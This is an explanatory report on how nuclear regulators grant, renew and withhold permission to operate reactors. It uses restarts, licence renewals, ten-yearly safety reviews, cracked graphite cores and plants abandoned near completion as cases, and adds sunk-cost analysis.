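In late October the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicted that the reactor could restart as soon as the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). It had not restarted by 30 November, when World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and bolted down the vessel's lid. The reactor was in cold shutdown, with its coolant at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat the plant and bring the reactor to criticality.

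*Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) reports that two more closed American plants are following the same route. One is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, has renamed Crane. Nuclear News reported that Constellation's senior licensing manager told an NRC conference in March 2026 that much of a nuclear operator's work normally follows a script, but "there's no script here" in a restart.

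### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and local consent

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture on Japan's west coast, is the world's largest nuclear power station by capacity. It belongs to TEPCO, which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. Unit 6 stopped for a routine inspection in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident. Japan then created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and required every reactor to meet new safety standards before it could run again.

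The NRA cleared Unit 6 against those standards in December 2017, after assessing both the design and TEPCO's fitness to run a reactor. In September 2020 an employee entered the control room using a colleague's identity card, and the NRA later learned that TEPCO had not adequately compensated for broken intruder detectors. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the site, which ruled out a restart. The design clearance remained valid throughout, but the NRA's favourable judgement of the company had lasted little more than three years. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after extra inspections.

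TEPCO loaded fuel into Unit 6 in June 2025 but did not start it, because it was waiting for the prefecture's answer. No Japanese statute gives a governor or mayor the power to approve or veto a restart. Utilities sign safety agreements with the communities that host their plants, and the national government seeks those communities' understanding before a reactor restarts. In practice, utilities wait for an answer because local authorities draw up the evacuation plans, and a company that ignored those authorities would face the consequences for decades.

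Local consent therefore works as a permission stage, because the reactor stays off until consent is given. But the law sets none of the usual criteria or deadlines for the decision, and a company that is refused has nothing to appeal against. The law also doesn't specify who speaks for the community. In Niigata, about 143,000 residents signed a petition for a referendum on the restart, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal in April 2025. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi announced his approval of the restart that November, and the assembly backed him on 22 December.

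Supporters of this arrangement can argue that people who would have to evacuate deserve a say, even if the statute gives them none. Its weakness is that nobody can tell a company what would be enough to win local approval. A law could keep the local decision while setting a timetable and requiring published reasons. Finland already sets out its municipalities' veto in law.

TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, a day later than planned because of an alarm fault found during control rod tests. Within hours, another alarm sounded as operators were withdrawing the rods, and TEPCO shut the reactor down. The company concluded that a small change in electric current, within the safe range, had set off the alarm. It changed the alarm's settings and restarted the reactor on 9 February. TEPCO may well have been right, but a change to an alarm's settings after it has sounded needs an independent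 check. Unit 6 returned to commercial operation in April.

| | Palisades | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it stopped | Owner closed it for good in May 2022 | Routine inspection in March 2012, then new national standards |
| Safety standards for restart | Largely those that applied just before closure | New standards written after Fukushima |
| Local decision | None required | Consent of the prefecture, by custom |
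| Fuel loading | August to November 2026 | June 2025 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Preparing for start-up | In commercial operation since April |

### What a first start-up does not have to test

A restarting reactor has a great advantage over a new one because years of operation have shown that its design works. That record can also mislead, because the plant and its staff may have changed since then.

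The least visible loss during a long shutdown is staff skill. Someone who joined Kashiwazaki-Kariwa just after Unit 6 stopped could have worked there for almost 14 years without seeing the unit run. Operators can practise on a simulator, but only if it behaves like the real plant. The NRC therefore asks inspectors to check the simulator as well as the training, and its March 2024 report on the Palisades simulator is the earliest restart inspection it lists. Simulators are less useful for other staff. In August 2026 the NRC (2026) recorded two violations at Palisades, which according to Dwyer (2026) concerned radiation exposure. They are weak evidence of lost skill, because both were of very low safety significance and plants that never closed have such lapses too.

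The regulator also loses information. The NRC tracks operating plants partly through performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. That indicator is valid only if the reactor has been critical for at least 2,400 hours, or 100 days, in the past year. The index for safety systems requires at least a year of new data. Inspectors have to supply the missing information, including for months after the restart.

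Equipment can also deteriorate while idle. Water with the wrong chemistry corrodes the pipes it is left in, and seals dry out. At Flamanville, poor storage clogged heat exchangers in a plant that had barely run. A company that expects to demolish a reactor has little reason to preserve it, so inspectors should ask how the company stored each system and when it decided to restart the reactor. They have to open and test equipment to establish its condition, because maintenance records may stop at the closure date.

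Some ageing dates from before the shutdown and cannot be repaired. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel of the reactor vessel more brittle. A shutdown prevents further damage but does not reverse existing damage, and no American owner has replaced a vessel. Members of the public regularly asked about this at meetings on Palisades, according to Nuclear News.

Finally, the safety case may meet only old standards. Holtec asked to restore the rules that applied to Palisades just before it closed. The argument for allowing this is that Entergy could have kept running the plant under those rules until 2031, and the temporary closure did not make the design worse. But a long shutdown is the cheapest time to improve an old plant, because the work does not interrupt electricity sales. The owner has also not yet committed all the money.

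In 2004 the NRC asked owners of pressurised-water reactors to show that loose debris would not block the flow of emergency cooling water after a pipe break. Palisades had not finished this work when it closed in 2022, and Holtec sent the NRC a schedule for the remaining actions in December 2024. Under the NRC's procedure, inspectors review such deferred items before a restart. A regulator can accept the old standards for a restart and still require the owner to meet them in full first.

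## How long permission lasts: expiry, renewal and periodic review

A permission to operate can go out of date as the plant ages or as engineers learn things that nobody knew when the regulator granted it. Some regulators, as in the United States, issue licences for a fixed term, and the company must apply again before the term ends. Others, as in Britain and France, issue licences with no end date but require a full safety review at regular intervals, usually every ten years.

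### What an American renewal examines

The Atomic Energy Act limits a reactor's operating licence to 40 years. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, Congress chose this limit "for antitrust and financial reasons", so it is not an estimate of how long a reactor can safely run. The operator can apply for renewals of up to 20 years each. Nearly all operating American reactors have had a first renewal, which takes them to 60 years. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) reported that 25 reactors had permission to run for 80 years, 16 of which the NRC had approved in the 18 months to June 2026.

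At renewal, the NRC examines whether ageing could make the plant less safe in the extra years, rather than reopening the whole safety case. It relies on its existing requirements and normal inspections for day-to-day safety. The review concentrates on long-lived parts that work without moving, such as the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and the concrete containment building. Routine tests usually catch a worn pump, but a cable's insulation can grow brittle for years without any sign. The company must show how it will manage the ageing of each of these long-lived parts. It must also re-examine calculations that assumed a limited life, such as how many times a pipe can heat up and cool down before it cracks.

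When the NRC decides whether to renew a reactor's license, it does not consider whether it would approve the same design today. It can order improvements at an existing plant at any time, but unless the plant lacks adequate protection, the NRC generally has to show that a substantial gain in safety justifies the cost. The United States therefore has no scheduled review that compares a reactor with current standards.

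The NRC must also assess the environmental effects of each renewal, and uses a generic analysis for many of them. Patel (2026) reported in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that an appeals court had upheld this practice in July.

### Running past the expiry date: Indian Point

A company that applies to renew its licence at least five years before it expires can keep operating under the old licence until the NRC decides. This rule, called timely renewal, lets the company continue during a delay, whereas at other permission stages it usually has to wait.

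Entergy applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of Indian Point 2 and 3, on the Hudson River north of New York City. New York State and environmental groups contested the application. In 2012 a federal court struck down the NRC's rule on the long-term storage of spent fuel. The NRC told Entergy the following spring that, because of the ruling, it would not renew Unit 2's licence before its expiry date. The licence reached that date on 28 September 2013, which Westfair Online described as a first for an American nuclear power plant. Unit 3's licence reached its expiry date in 2015.

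The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (2013) records that, while the renewal decision was pending, Entergy offered to confirm that it had carried out every renewal commitment due by the expiry date and to write its ageing programmes into the plant's safety analysis report. The NRC therefore gained much of the practical benefit of renewal before it had finished judging whether those programmes were good enough.

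The NRC renewed both licences on 17 September 2018, more than 11 years after the application and almost five years after Unit 2's expiry date (NRC, 2018). By then Entergy had agreed with New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper to close the plant, and had asked for a shorter term. The new licences ran only to April 2024 and April 2025. Entergy shut Unit 2 in 2020 and Unit 3 in 2021.

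Timely renewal lets a plant keep operating past the expiry date while the regulator decides. This stops a slow regulator or a determined opponent from closing a sound plant by delaying the decision, but it also gives the regulator less reason to hurry. A designer of the licensing system could keep some pressure on both sides by capping the extra time or by requiring the regulator to publish an interim safety finding each year until it decides.

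### Faster reviews and longer terms

Recent reviews have been much quicker. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported the NRC had approved second renewals for the Hatch and Robinson plants in 2026 after reviews of 12 months or less. Michele Sampson, an NRC official, said the one-year schedule depends on a high-quality application and complications can still slow a review.

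The NRC also plans to stop requiring its independent advisory committee to review every renewal. The requirement will end in February 2027 unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw the rule that narrows the committee's work. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, gives the estimated saving as 87.5 review hours per renewal. That is about two weeks' work for one person, which is little time to spend if the committee occasionally notices something the staff missed.

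The NRC's July 2026 licensing package would raise the maximum length of a licence renewal from 20 years to 40. A reactor with a 60-year licence could then get permission to run for 100 years in total, and one with an 80-year licence for 120, although no power reactor anywhere has yet run for 60 years.

The NRC argues that most American reactors have already passed 40 years under approved ageing programmes, and that its inspectors have confirmed companies find and fix ageing problems in time. It has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of ageing that companies could not deal with. It also notes that a renewed licence does not guarantee that a plant will last the full term, since the company must still deal with any deterioration before it threatens safety.

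The main argument against the change comes from the NRC's own reasoning in 1991, when it chose a 20-year limit to create "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing. Longer terms would mean fewer such opportunities and fewer chances for the public to request a hearing. In the same July document, the NRC warns that new kinds of degradation may emerge and known ones may progress faster than expected. Its current guidance on ageing covers only 80 years of operation.

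The package would also let companies apply more than 20 years before expiry, which they currently need an exemption to do. The owner of a new reactor could apply in its first year for permission to run from year 40 to year 80, so the evidence could be almost 80 years old by the time that permission expired. The NRC would require the company to update the renewed licence before the extra period began, and would expect the owner of an unfamiliar design to explain how it would deal with the uncertainties. These safeguards would help, but updating an approved licence is less demanding than winning approval again.

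In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. It had not done so by early that month.

### Ten-year reviews in Britain and France

A British nuclear site licence has no expiry date, but licence condition 15 requires the company to carry out a periodic safety review every ten years. The review compares the plant's condition, design, operating record and organisation, and its exposure to outside hazards such as floods and earthquakes, with current standards. Where the plant falls short, the company must make any reasonably practicable improvement. ONR assesses the review and can press for further work, but the licence continues unless ONR acts to stop the plant.

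An old plant often cannot match the design of a new one. Engineers can add a diesel generator, but they cannot easily thicken a containment building or move safety equipment into separate rooms. The company then has to show that other measures reduce the risk far enough, or accept a limit on how it runs the plant. If neither is possible, the plant has to close.

French licences are also open-ended, and French law requires a review every ten years. EDF checks each reactor against the rules that already apply to it, then looks for ways to bring its safety closer to that of newer designs. When its 32 oldest reactors approached 40 years of operation, EDF compared them with the EPR, which has a chamber to catch and cool molten fuel after a severe accident. EDF could not build such a chamber under an existing reactor, so it planned to let the molten fuel spread across the concrete floor and then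 flood it with water. In February 2021 ASN set the conditions for these reactors to continue operating, with deadlines for the improvements. Some deadlines fall years after the ten-yearly shutdown, so a reactor can keep running for a time with known shortcomings.

| | United States | Great Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of licence | 40 years, then renewals of up to 20 | No end date | No end date |
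| Scheduled reassessment | At renewal, mainly of ageing | Every ten years, of the whole plant | Every ten years, of the whole plant |
| Main comparison | The requirements already in the plant's licence | Current standards | Existing rules and the aims set for newer reactors |
| If the regulator has not decided in time | The plant runs on if the company applied early enough | The plant runs on | The plant runs on |

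The British test has a weakness when a plant is near the end of its life, because an improvement then has few years in which to reduce risk. Suppose a £30 million change would avoid harm worth £0.5 million a year, and the regulator requires companies to spend up to ten times the benefit. If the plant will close in three years, the limit is £15 million and the company does not have to make the change. If the company later extends the plant's life by three years, and then by three more, each new calculation gives the same result. A single calculation over all nine years would have set the limit at £45 million and required the change.

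Britain's gas-cooled reactors could raise this problem, since DESNZ notes that their operating lives have been extended several times. Nuclear News' *EDF fleet update has encouraging news for U.K. nuclear industry* (2026) reported that EDF had extended the lives of Hartlepool and Heysham by a year, to March 2028, and hoped to keep them running until at least 2030. A regulator can avoid the problem by assuming the longest operating life the owner realistically hopes for. At Sizewell B, EDF is seeking a 20-year extension, from 2035 to 2055, which would allow much more time for the benefits of improvements to justify their cost.

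### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B

Some damage develops too quickly for a ten-year review to catch. In early 2017 ONR accepted EDF's periodic safety review of two British nuclear power stations, Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B, which both started up in 1976. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR had also accepted a revised safety case for their graphite cores, with recommendations. About a year later, an inspection of Hunterston B's Reactor 3 found more cracked graphite than its safety case allowed.

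ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) explains how the graphite cores crack. Each core contains about 3,000 graphite bricks, 825 millimetres high, which lock together with keys and slots. The graphite slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, and the bricks form channels for the fuel, cooling gas and control rods. Years of radiation make the graphite shrink, and stress builds up at the slots until a brick splits from top to bottom. The main danger is that an earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and stop the control rods from entering.

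EDF's analysis had shown that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and the company had set a lower operating allowance of 350 to leave a margin. In March 2018 the number exceeded 350 but was well below 700, and the reactor stayed shut. EDF's predictions were wrong because they did not allow for one cracked brick causing its neighbour to crack.

EDF's new safety case raised the tolerance level to 1,331 and dropped the lower allowance. EDF predicted up to 781 cracked bricks after six more months of operation, which would have exceeded the old tolerance level. ONR had reasons to accept the new figure, although a regulator should be wary when a limit almost doubles after a plant has breached its allowance. The total is a crude measure, because a brick with one crack less than 6 millimetres wide behaves almost like an intact one. Bricks with two or more cracks matter more, and EDF predicted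 only 49 of those, against a tolerance level of 300.

EDF's new work also included less favourable findings. An earthquake would rock the core as well as shake it from side to side, and some of the keys could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed. ONR pressed EDF to account for bricks that might crack during the earthquake. EDF estimated that up to 100 more could develop multiple cracks, for a total of about 150. Predictions of the core's condition by ONR's independent advisers agreed well with EDF's. The reassessment was thorough, although ONR's specialist noted that EDF had not shown any margin beyond the new tolerance level.

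In August 2020, nearly two and a half years after the shutdown, ONR let Reactor 3 run for about six months. It set the limit as the total heat produced since the core first started, measured in terawatt-days. A reactor running at 80% power takes just over two years to produce one terawatt-day.

The four reactors received a series of such permissions. The table draws on World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4* for the first permission. The rest come from ONR announcements: ONR (2020), ONR (2021) for Hinkley Point B, and ONR (2021) for Hunterston B's last period.

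| Permission | Reactor | Limit on total heat, in terawatt-days | Approximate operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Hunterston B Reactor 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | Hunterston B Reactor 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | Hunterston B Reactor 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| March 2021 | Hinkley Point B Reactor 3 | 17.55 | Two periods of 6 months, with an inspection between |
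| March 2021 | Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 | 17.3 | Two periods of 6 months, with an inspection between |
| April 2021 | Hunterston B Reactor 3 | 16.7 | 6 months, then closure |
| April 2021 | Hunterston B Reactor 4 | 16.52 | 6 months, then closure |

Hinkley Point B had also received shorter permissions before these. An ONR inspector supported operating Reactor 3 there for three months, on the basis that any longer period would need a new safety case.

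### Output limits and dates

An output limit suits graphite because the damage builds up with the reactor's neutron output, and therefore with its heat. Hunterston B's Reactor 3 stood idle for more than two years while EDF prepared its case, and the graphite hardly aged. A permission with an end date could have expired during that time, and would also have given EDF a reason to run the reactor as hard as possible before the deadline.

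Hinkley Point B's Reactor 4 had both kinds of limit. Its maintenance schedule required a shutdown within three years of ONR's last start-up consent, by 24 May 2021. ONR's *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021) describes EDF's request to postpone the shutdown to 24 May 2022. Even with the extra year, the reactor would run for at most 1,011 days between the two maintenance shutdowns, fewer than the 1,095 in a full three-year period, because it had already been shut for so long. ONR agreed to the request after calculating that the extra year would raise the estimated frequency of the most serious class of accident by 1.5%.

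The extension left the graphite limit in place, so the reactor still had to stop for a core inspection after about six months of operation. ONR's specialists also looked at equipment that can deteriorate whether or not the reactor is running, including instruments that drift out of adjustment. A fixed date suits such equipment better than a limit on operating time.

Output is only an indirect measure of cracking. When the March 2018 inspection found too many cracks in Hunterston B's Reactor 3, the old safety case's limit of 16.7 terawatt-days would have let the reactor run for roughly another year. Operators can track output continuously, but they have to shut the reactor down and look inside to find out how many bricks have cracked.

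### Choosing the interval

A designer can start by estimating the shortest time in which the plant could credibly use up its safety margin. At Hunterston B, EDF predicted 781 cracked bricks after six months and 943 after 12, an increase of 162. At that rate, the number would have taken another 20 months to rise from 781 to the tolerance level of 1,331. The safety case still covered only six months, presumably because earlier predictions had been wrong. Each inspection then tested the new predictions. When knowledge is poor, a short permission produces evidence as well as limiting the damage.

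Frequent reviews are expensive, especially if the plant has to stop selling electricity. They also take up specialists' time, which is wasted if there is nothing new to learn yet. Hinkley Point B therefore had several review intervals at once: ten years for the whole plant, three years for major maintenance and about six months of operation for the graphite. Someone designing a permission scheme can do the same, and also require an early review whenever a measurement falls outside its predicted range.

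### When renewal becomes automatic

If everyone expects a renewal to succeed, the review can become a formality. The NRC has never refused to renew a power reactor's licence on safety grounds. In 2007 its inspector general found that staff reports on renewals sometimes repeated the company's wording without showing how the staff had checked it.

A low refusal rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because the owner of a poor plant may give up before the regulator decides. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was meant to be one of the first American plants to seek renewal, but its owner closed it in 1992 after NRC staff questioned the condition of its reactor vessel. That closure does not count as a refusal. Withdrawal figures are useful only if they include the reasons, since owners also withdraw applications when electricity prices fall.

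Reviews can also be demanding even when most end in approval. ONR eventually let all four graphite-cored reactors run again, but one of them waited nearly two and a half years while EDF reworked its analysis. The approval rate is less informative than how often reviews change the length of the permission, the inspection programme or the plant itself. The reason for a change also matters. Indian Point received a shorter term because of a legal settlement, and the NRC had not found that the plant was ageing too fast.

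Review times can also help in judging whether renewal reviews are thorough. Twelve months may be adequate for a familiar design, since the NRC can learn from dozens of earlier renewals. It would be more worrying if reviews of plants with unusual ageing problems also took 12 months and led to the same conditions as the rest.

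## Refusing a plant that is already built

A company refused permission just before first operation has spent billions and sold no electricity, whereas a plant seeking renewal has been selling it for decades. That is reason to doubt whether a regulator would ever refuse at that stage. Several finished or nearly finished nuclear plants have never gone into service, but in most of these cases someone other than the safety regulator made the final decision.

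### Shoreham: a licence for a plant that would never run

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the Shoreham plant in the 1960s at a projected cost of up to $75 million. It finished the reactor in 1984, more than ten years late, for about $5.5 billion, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power".

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required companies to plan evacuations with state and local governments. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not evacuate safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo ordered state officials not to approve any LILCO plan. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that the NRC had refused to issue an operating licence without state approval. The NRC did allow tests at up to 5% of full power from July 1985.

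In late 1987 the NRC changed the rule to let a company write its own evacuation plan, on the assumption that officials would cooperate in a real emergency. An NRC licensing board accepted this "realism" argument in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*. The commissioners voted 4 to 0 for a full-power licence on 20 April 1989, and Taylor (1992), in *Shoreham Nuclear Power Station License Transfer*, dates the licence to the following day.

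By then LILCO had promised not to use it. Under a settlement of 28 February 1989, New York State would take over the plant for $1 and LILCO would get a decade of annual rate increases. Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that an earlier draft contained a "standstill clause" that would have kept Shoreham at its test level even with a full licence. The state thus stopped a plant that the federal safety regulator approved, by compensating its owner largely with customers' money.

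The low-power tests made closure more expensive. They were equivalent to only about two days at full power, according to the NRC, but they made the reactor radioactive, and decommissioning it cost $186 million. A regulator that expects a serious dispute over the final permission should try to settle the dispute before allowing the first chain reaction.

Seabrook in New Hampshire faced a similar obstacle, because neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning. The Bangor Daily News reported that Seabrook's owners completed the $6.6 billion plant in 1986 but did not receive an operating licence until 1990. No state bought out the owners, and the plant went into regular operation.

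### Five other plants

Austrian power companies began building Zwentendorf, a 692-megawatt reactor on the Danube, in 1972. They had finished it by 5 November 1978, when a law allowing nuclear power lost a referendum by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The result was binding, as Nuclear Heritage's *Zwentendorf NPP* explains, and parliament banned nuclear power that December. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason besides safety to vote no.

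The state of North Rhine-Westphalia was responsible for licensing the fast reactor at Kalkar, in western Germany, on behalf of the federal government. The state issued a series of construction permits, but from the mid-1980s it withheld the last permission needed to load fuel and start up, citing doubts about safety. By then the state government also opposed the project politically. The federal government had the power to instruct the state, but it abandoned the reactor in March 1991.

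In the Philippines, Westinghouse had almost finished the Bataan plant when President Ferdinand Marcos fell from power in February 1986. After the Chernobyl accident that April, Corazon Aquino's new government decided not to operate the plant. It cited safety and also suspected corruption in the contract. The country kept repaying the plant's debts until 2007.

The owners of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio described it as 97% complete. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction because the owners could not show that the work met the required quality. Checking and repairing the work would have raised the plant's total cost from about $1.7 billion to around $3 billion or more. In January 1984 the owners decided to turn Zimmer into a coal plant.

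Mülheim-Kärlich, also in Germany, ran commercially for just over a year. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled its first construction permit, because the state of Rhineland-Palatinate had not properly assessed the earthquake risk after the builders moved the reactor building by about 70 metres. The state issued a new permit in 1990, but the courts annulled that one too, with the final ruling in 1998.

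| Plant | Approximate cost | Condition | Who stopped it, and on what ground | Did the safety regulator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | 5.2 to 14 billion schillings, depending on the source | Finished | Voters, who rejected nuclear power | No |
| Shoreham | $5.5 billion | Finished and tested at low power | New York State, by agreement with the owner, over evacuation | No; it withheld the full licence for years, then granted it in April 1989 |
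| Kalkar | DM 7 billion | Finished, without fuel in the reactor | The state blocked start-up over safety, then the federal government gave up | In effect; the state licensing authority withheld the last permission |
| Bataan | $2.3 billion | Almost finished | The new government, over safety and alleged corruption | No |
| Zimmer | $1.7 billion | 97%, according to its owners | The owners, over the cost of correcting poor construction | No; it halted the work |
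| Mülheim-Kärlich | DM 7 billion | In operation | A court, over the earthquake assessment | No; the licensing authority had approved it |

Kalkar comes closest to a refusal by a safety regulator, although the authority there was an elected government that opposed the plant. At Zimmer, the regulator imposed a condition that the owners could not afford to meet. These are the famous failures, but more than 600 power reactors have gone into operation worldwide, so a late permission stage nearly always ends in approval.

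In January 1984 an American licensing board refused outright to grant an operating licence to Byron, a nearly finished nuclear plant in Illinois, because it lacked confidence in the quality of the contractors' work. An NRC appeal board sent the case back for more evidence that May. After further inspections, the licensing board approved the plant in October, and Byron has operated since 1985. The refusal forced the owner to produce evidence that the board had found missing.

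### What remains to be paid

Two pressures favour a finished plant. One is the sunk cost error, which is continuing because of money already spent that no later decision can recover. The other is the sound argument that a nearly finished plant, with little left to pay for and all its benefits ahead, can be worth completing even if starting it was a mistake.

An invented example shows the difference. A plant costs £10 billion to build and will be worth £12 billion once it operates. It also needs a safety change that costs £3 billion if the company makes it from the start.

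| Situation | Calculation (£ billion) | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent; change costs 3 | 12 − 10 − 3 = −1 | Abandon |
| 9 spent; change still costs 3 | 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 | Finish, with the change |
| 9 spent; late work doubles the change to 6 | 12 − 1 − 6 = 5 | Finish, with the change |
| 9 spent; change now costs 12 | 12 − 1 − 12 = −1 | Abandon |

The £9 billion already spent affects the calculations only because it leaves just £1 billion of ordinary construction to buy, not because it makes the plant more valuable.

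Refusal is harder to justify once a plant is built, even for a regulator who ignores sunk costs, because only the remaining costs count against the plant's benefits. Suppose a plant has a hazard that no change can remove. Leaving that hazard aside, refusing the plant before construction gives up a net gain of £2 billion, but refusing it after £9 billion has been spent gives up £11 billion. If the expected harm were £5 billion, an authority that only weighed benefits against harm would reject the plant before construction and accept the same, equally dangerous plant when it was nearly finished. A law that sets an absolute limit on risk avoids this result, because the regulator must refuse any plant above the limit, whatever it is worth.

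The same arithmetic gives the regulator more leverage when it demands changes. Before construction, the company would abandon the project over any change costing more than £2 billion. Later, it would pay up to £11 billion rather than lose the plant, so a threat to abandon the project over a £6 billion change is probably a bluff.

However, a British regulator can't demand a change merely because the company can afford it. A change that was reasonably practicable at £3 billion may no longer be if the cost rises to £6 billion.

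Giving way also affects later projects. A company that expects to avoid the change can expect to make £2 billion over the whole project, while one that has to make the change late loses £4 billion (12 − 10 − 6). If companies know that the regulator will insist on the change, they have good reason to raise the problem early or not to build at all.

If the change costs £12 billion, demanding it amounts to refusing the plant, and the regulator should say so openly. If the plant is not safe enough without the change, the right decision is to abandon it. If a cheaper measure would be enough, the regulator should have to explain why it asked for the expensive one. The sunk cost error also does most damage here, because a manager who cannot bear to write off the £9 billion already spent may spend another £13 billion to get a plant worth £12 billion.

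In 2019 EDF asked the French regulator, ASN, whether it could start up Flamanville 3 with eight faulty welds in the steam pipes and repair them around 2024. ASN told it to repair them before start-up. EDF estimated the extra cost at €1.5 billion but went on to finish the plant.

The percentage of a plant that has been built is a poor guide to whether to refuse it. At Zimmer, "97% complete" described how much the builders had installed, but much of that work needed checking and possibly replacing, so finishing the plant could have cost nearly as much as the owners had already spent.

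Nobody knows the remaining cost exactly. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1993) worked out when a company should start or continue a project whose cost is uncertain, using American nuclear plants of the 1980s as an example. A company can discover some costs only by building, such as how much labour a difficult design needs. That can justify continuing for a while with a project that looks slightly unprofitable, because the work shows whether to go on. Other costs depend on things outside the company's control, such as wages or new safety rules, and uncertainty about those is a reason to wait. A company that continues a troubled project is therefore not necessarily making a sunk cost error.

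### How strong is the sunk cost error?

Much of the early evidence for the sunk cost effect comes from questionnaires. In a well-known example, people imagined they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 people, 33 chose the $100 trip. People may behave differently when they can lose real money. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reproduced the effect in hypothetical scenarios but found the opposite in a paid experiment, where people who had invested more at first were less likely to continue.

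Evidence from real companies is hard to interpret, because buyers who pay a high price usually had stronger reasons to want what they bought. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2020) avoids this problem by studying 558 takeovers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and completion, the takeover became more expensive by chance. Buyers that paid more for this reason were less likely to sell the acquired business later. An increase in cost from the lower to the upper quartile reduced the rate of sale by 8 to 9%. The link weakened by 30 to 50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left. This is good evidence that experienced managers make the error, but the effect is modest, and selling a subsidiary is a different decision from abandoning a reactor.

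The evidence is weaker for nuclear plants. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) is a detailed case study of LILCO's decisions over the 23 years in which Shoreham's cost rose from $75 million to more than $5 billion. It supports a model in which the reasons for continuing change over time. At first a project looks profitable, then managers need to justify their earlier choices, and eventually the organisation's structure and politics keep it going. Ross and Staw also used the settlement with New York to develop a theory of how such episodes end.

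Ross and Staw studied a whole organisation, whereas most earlier studies had looked at individuals. But they had only one case, and a notorious one, so they could not show how often companies behave like LILCO. It is also hard to tell error from sound reasoning in such a history. By the early 1980s LILCO had little construction left to pay for, so even a company that ignored sunk costs might have continued.

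In *Throwing good money after bad?*, De Bondt and Makhija (1988) looked at the American nuclear industry more broadly, using reviews in which state utility commissions judged whether companies had spent money prudently. The commissions refused many companies even partial recovery of their construction costs. De Bondt and Makhija considered the mismanagement described in the reviews consistent with throwing good money after bad.

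That covers many more plants, but commissions judge with hindsight and have a political interest in keeping bills low. Poor management can also raise costs without any sunk cost error. A company that expected its customers to repay its spending had a selfish reason to continue with a project even if it knew the project was bad. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of project funding that produced the same pattern of overspending even though the decision-makers made no mistakes.

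American companies also cancelled orders for 117 nuclear plants between 1972 and 1990, according to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*. Many of those plants were far from finished, so the cancellations fit the arithmetic above and the psychology equally well.

### When changing the plant is riskier than leaving it

A company may also argue that altering a finished plant would create more danger than it removed, which is probably part of what ONR means by "reverse" risk arguments. Workers have to cut into sound structures, lift heavy parts over equipment that already works, and make new welds in cramped places. They may damage something nearby, and engineers then have to repeat tests the plant had already passed.

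Such an argument can be right, so the regulator needs to see the numbers. Suppose that rerouting some cables takes 100 workers a year, and that such work kills two in every 100,000 workers a year. The work would then cause an expected 0.002 deaths. If the new route cuts the annual chance of an accident that would kill 100 people by one in 100,000, it saves an expected 0.04 lives over 40 years, 20 times as many as the work takes. If it cuts that chance by only one in 10 million, it saves 0.0004 lives, and the work causes five times as many deaths as it prevents.

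A company's argument against making repairs is usually weakest before the reactor becomes radioactive. At Flamanville, postponing the weld repairs until after start-up would have strengthened EDF's case for never doing them. An inspector should also check that the company has considered safer ways of doing the work and cheaper partial measures, rather than only comparing the most disruptive version of the change with doing nothing. The inspector can also ask whether the company would accept the same risk to workers if it needed the repair to sell electricity.

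### Making a late refusal possible

Deciding earlier is the most effective remedy, since refusal in the example costs £2 billion before construction and £11 billion near the end. An early stage can settle whether the site and the basic design are acceptable, and whether the public will allow the plant at all, which Austria could have settled by holding its referendum in 1972.

But no early review could have found the poor workmanship at Zimmer, because the work had not been done yet. At Shoreham, the evacuation rule came after construction had begun. The second review under Part 50 exists partly to catch such problems, but a regulator also needs intermediate hold points so that it finds bad work after the first hundred welds rather than at the end of construction.

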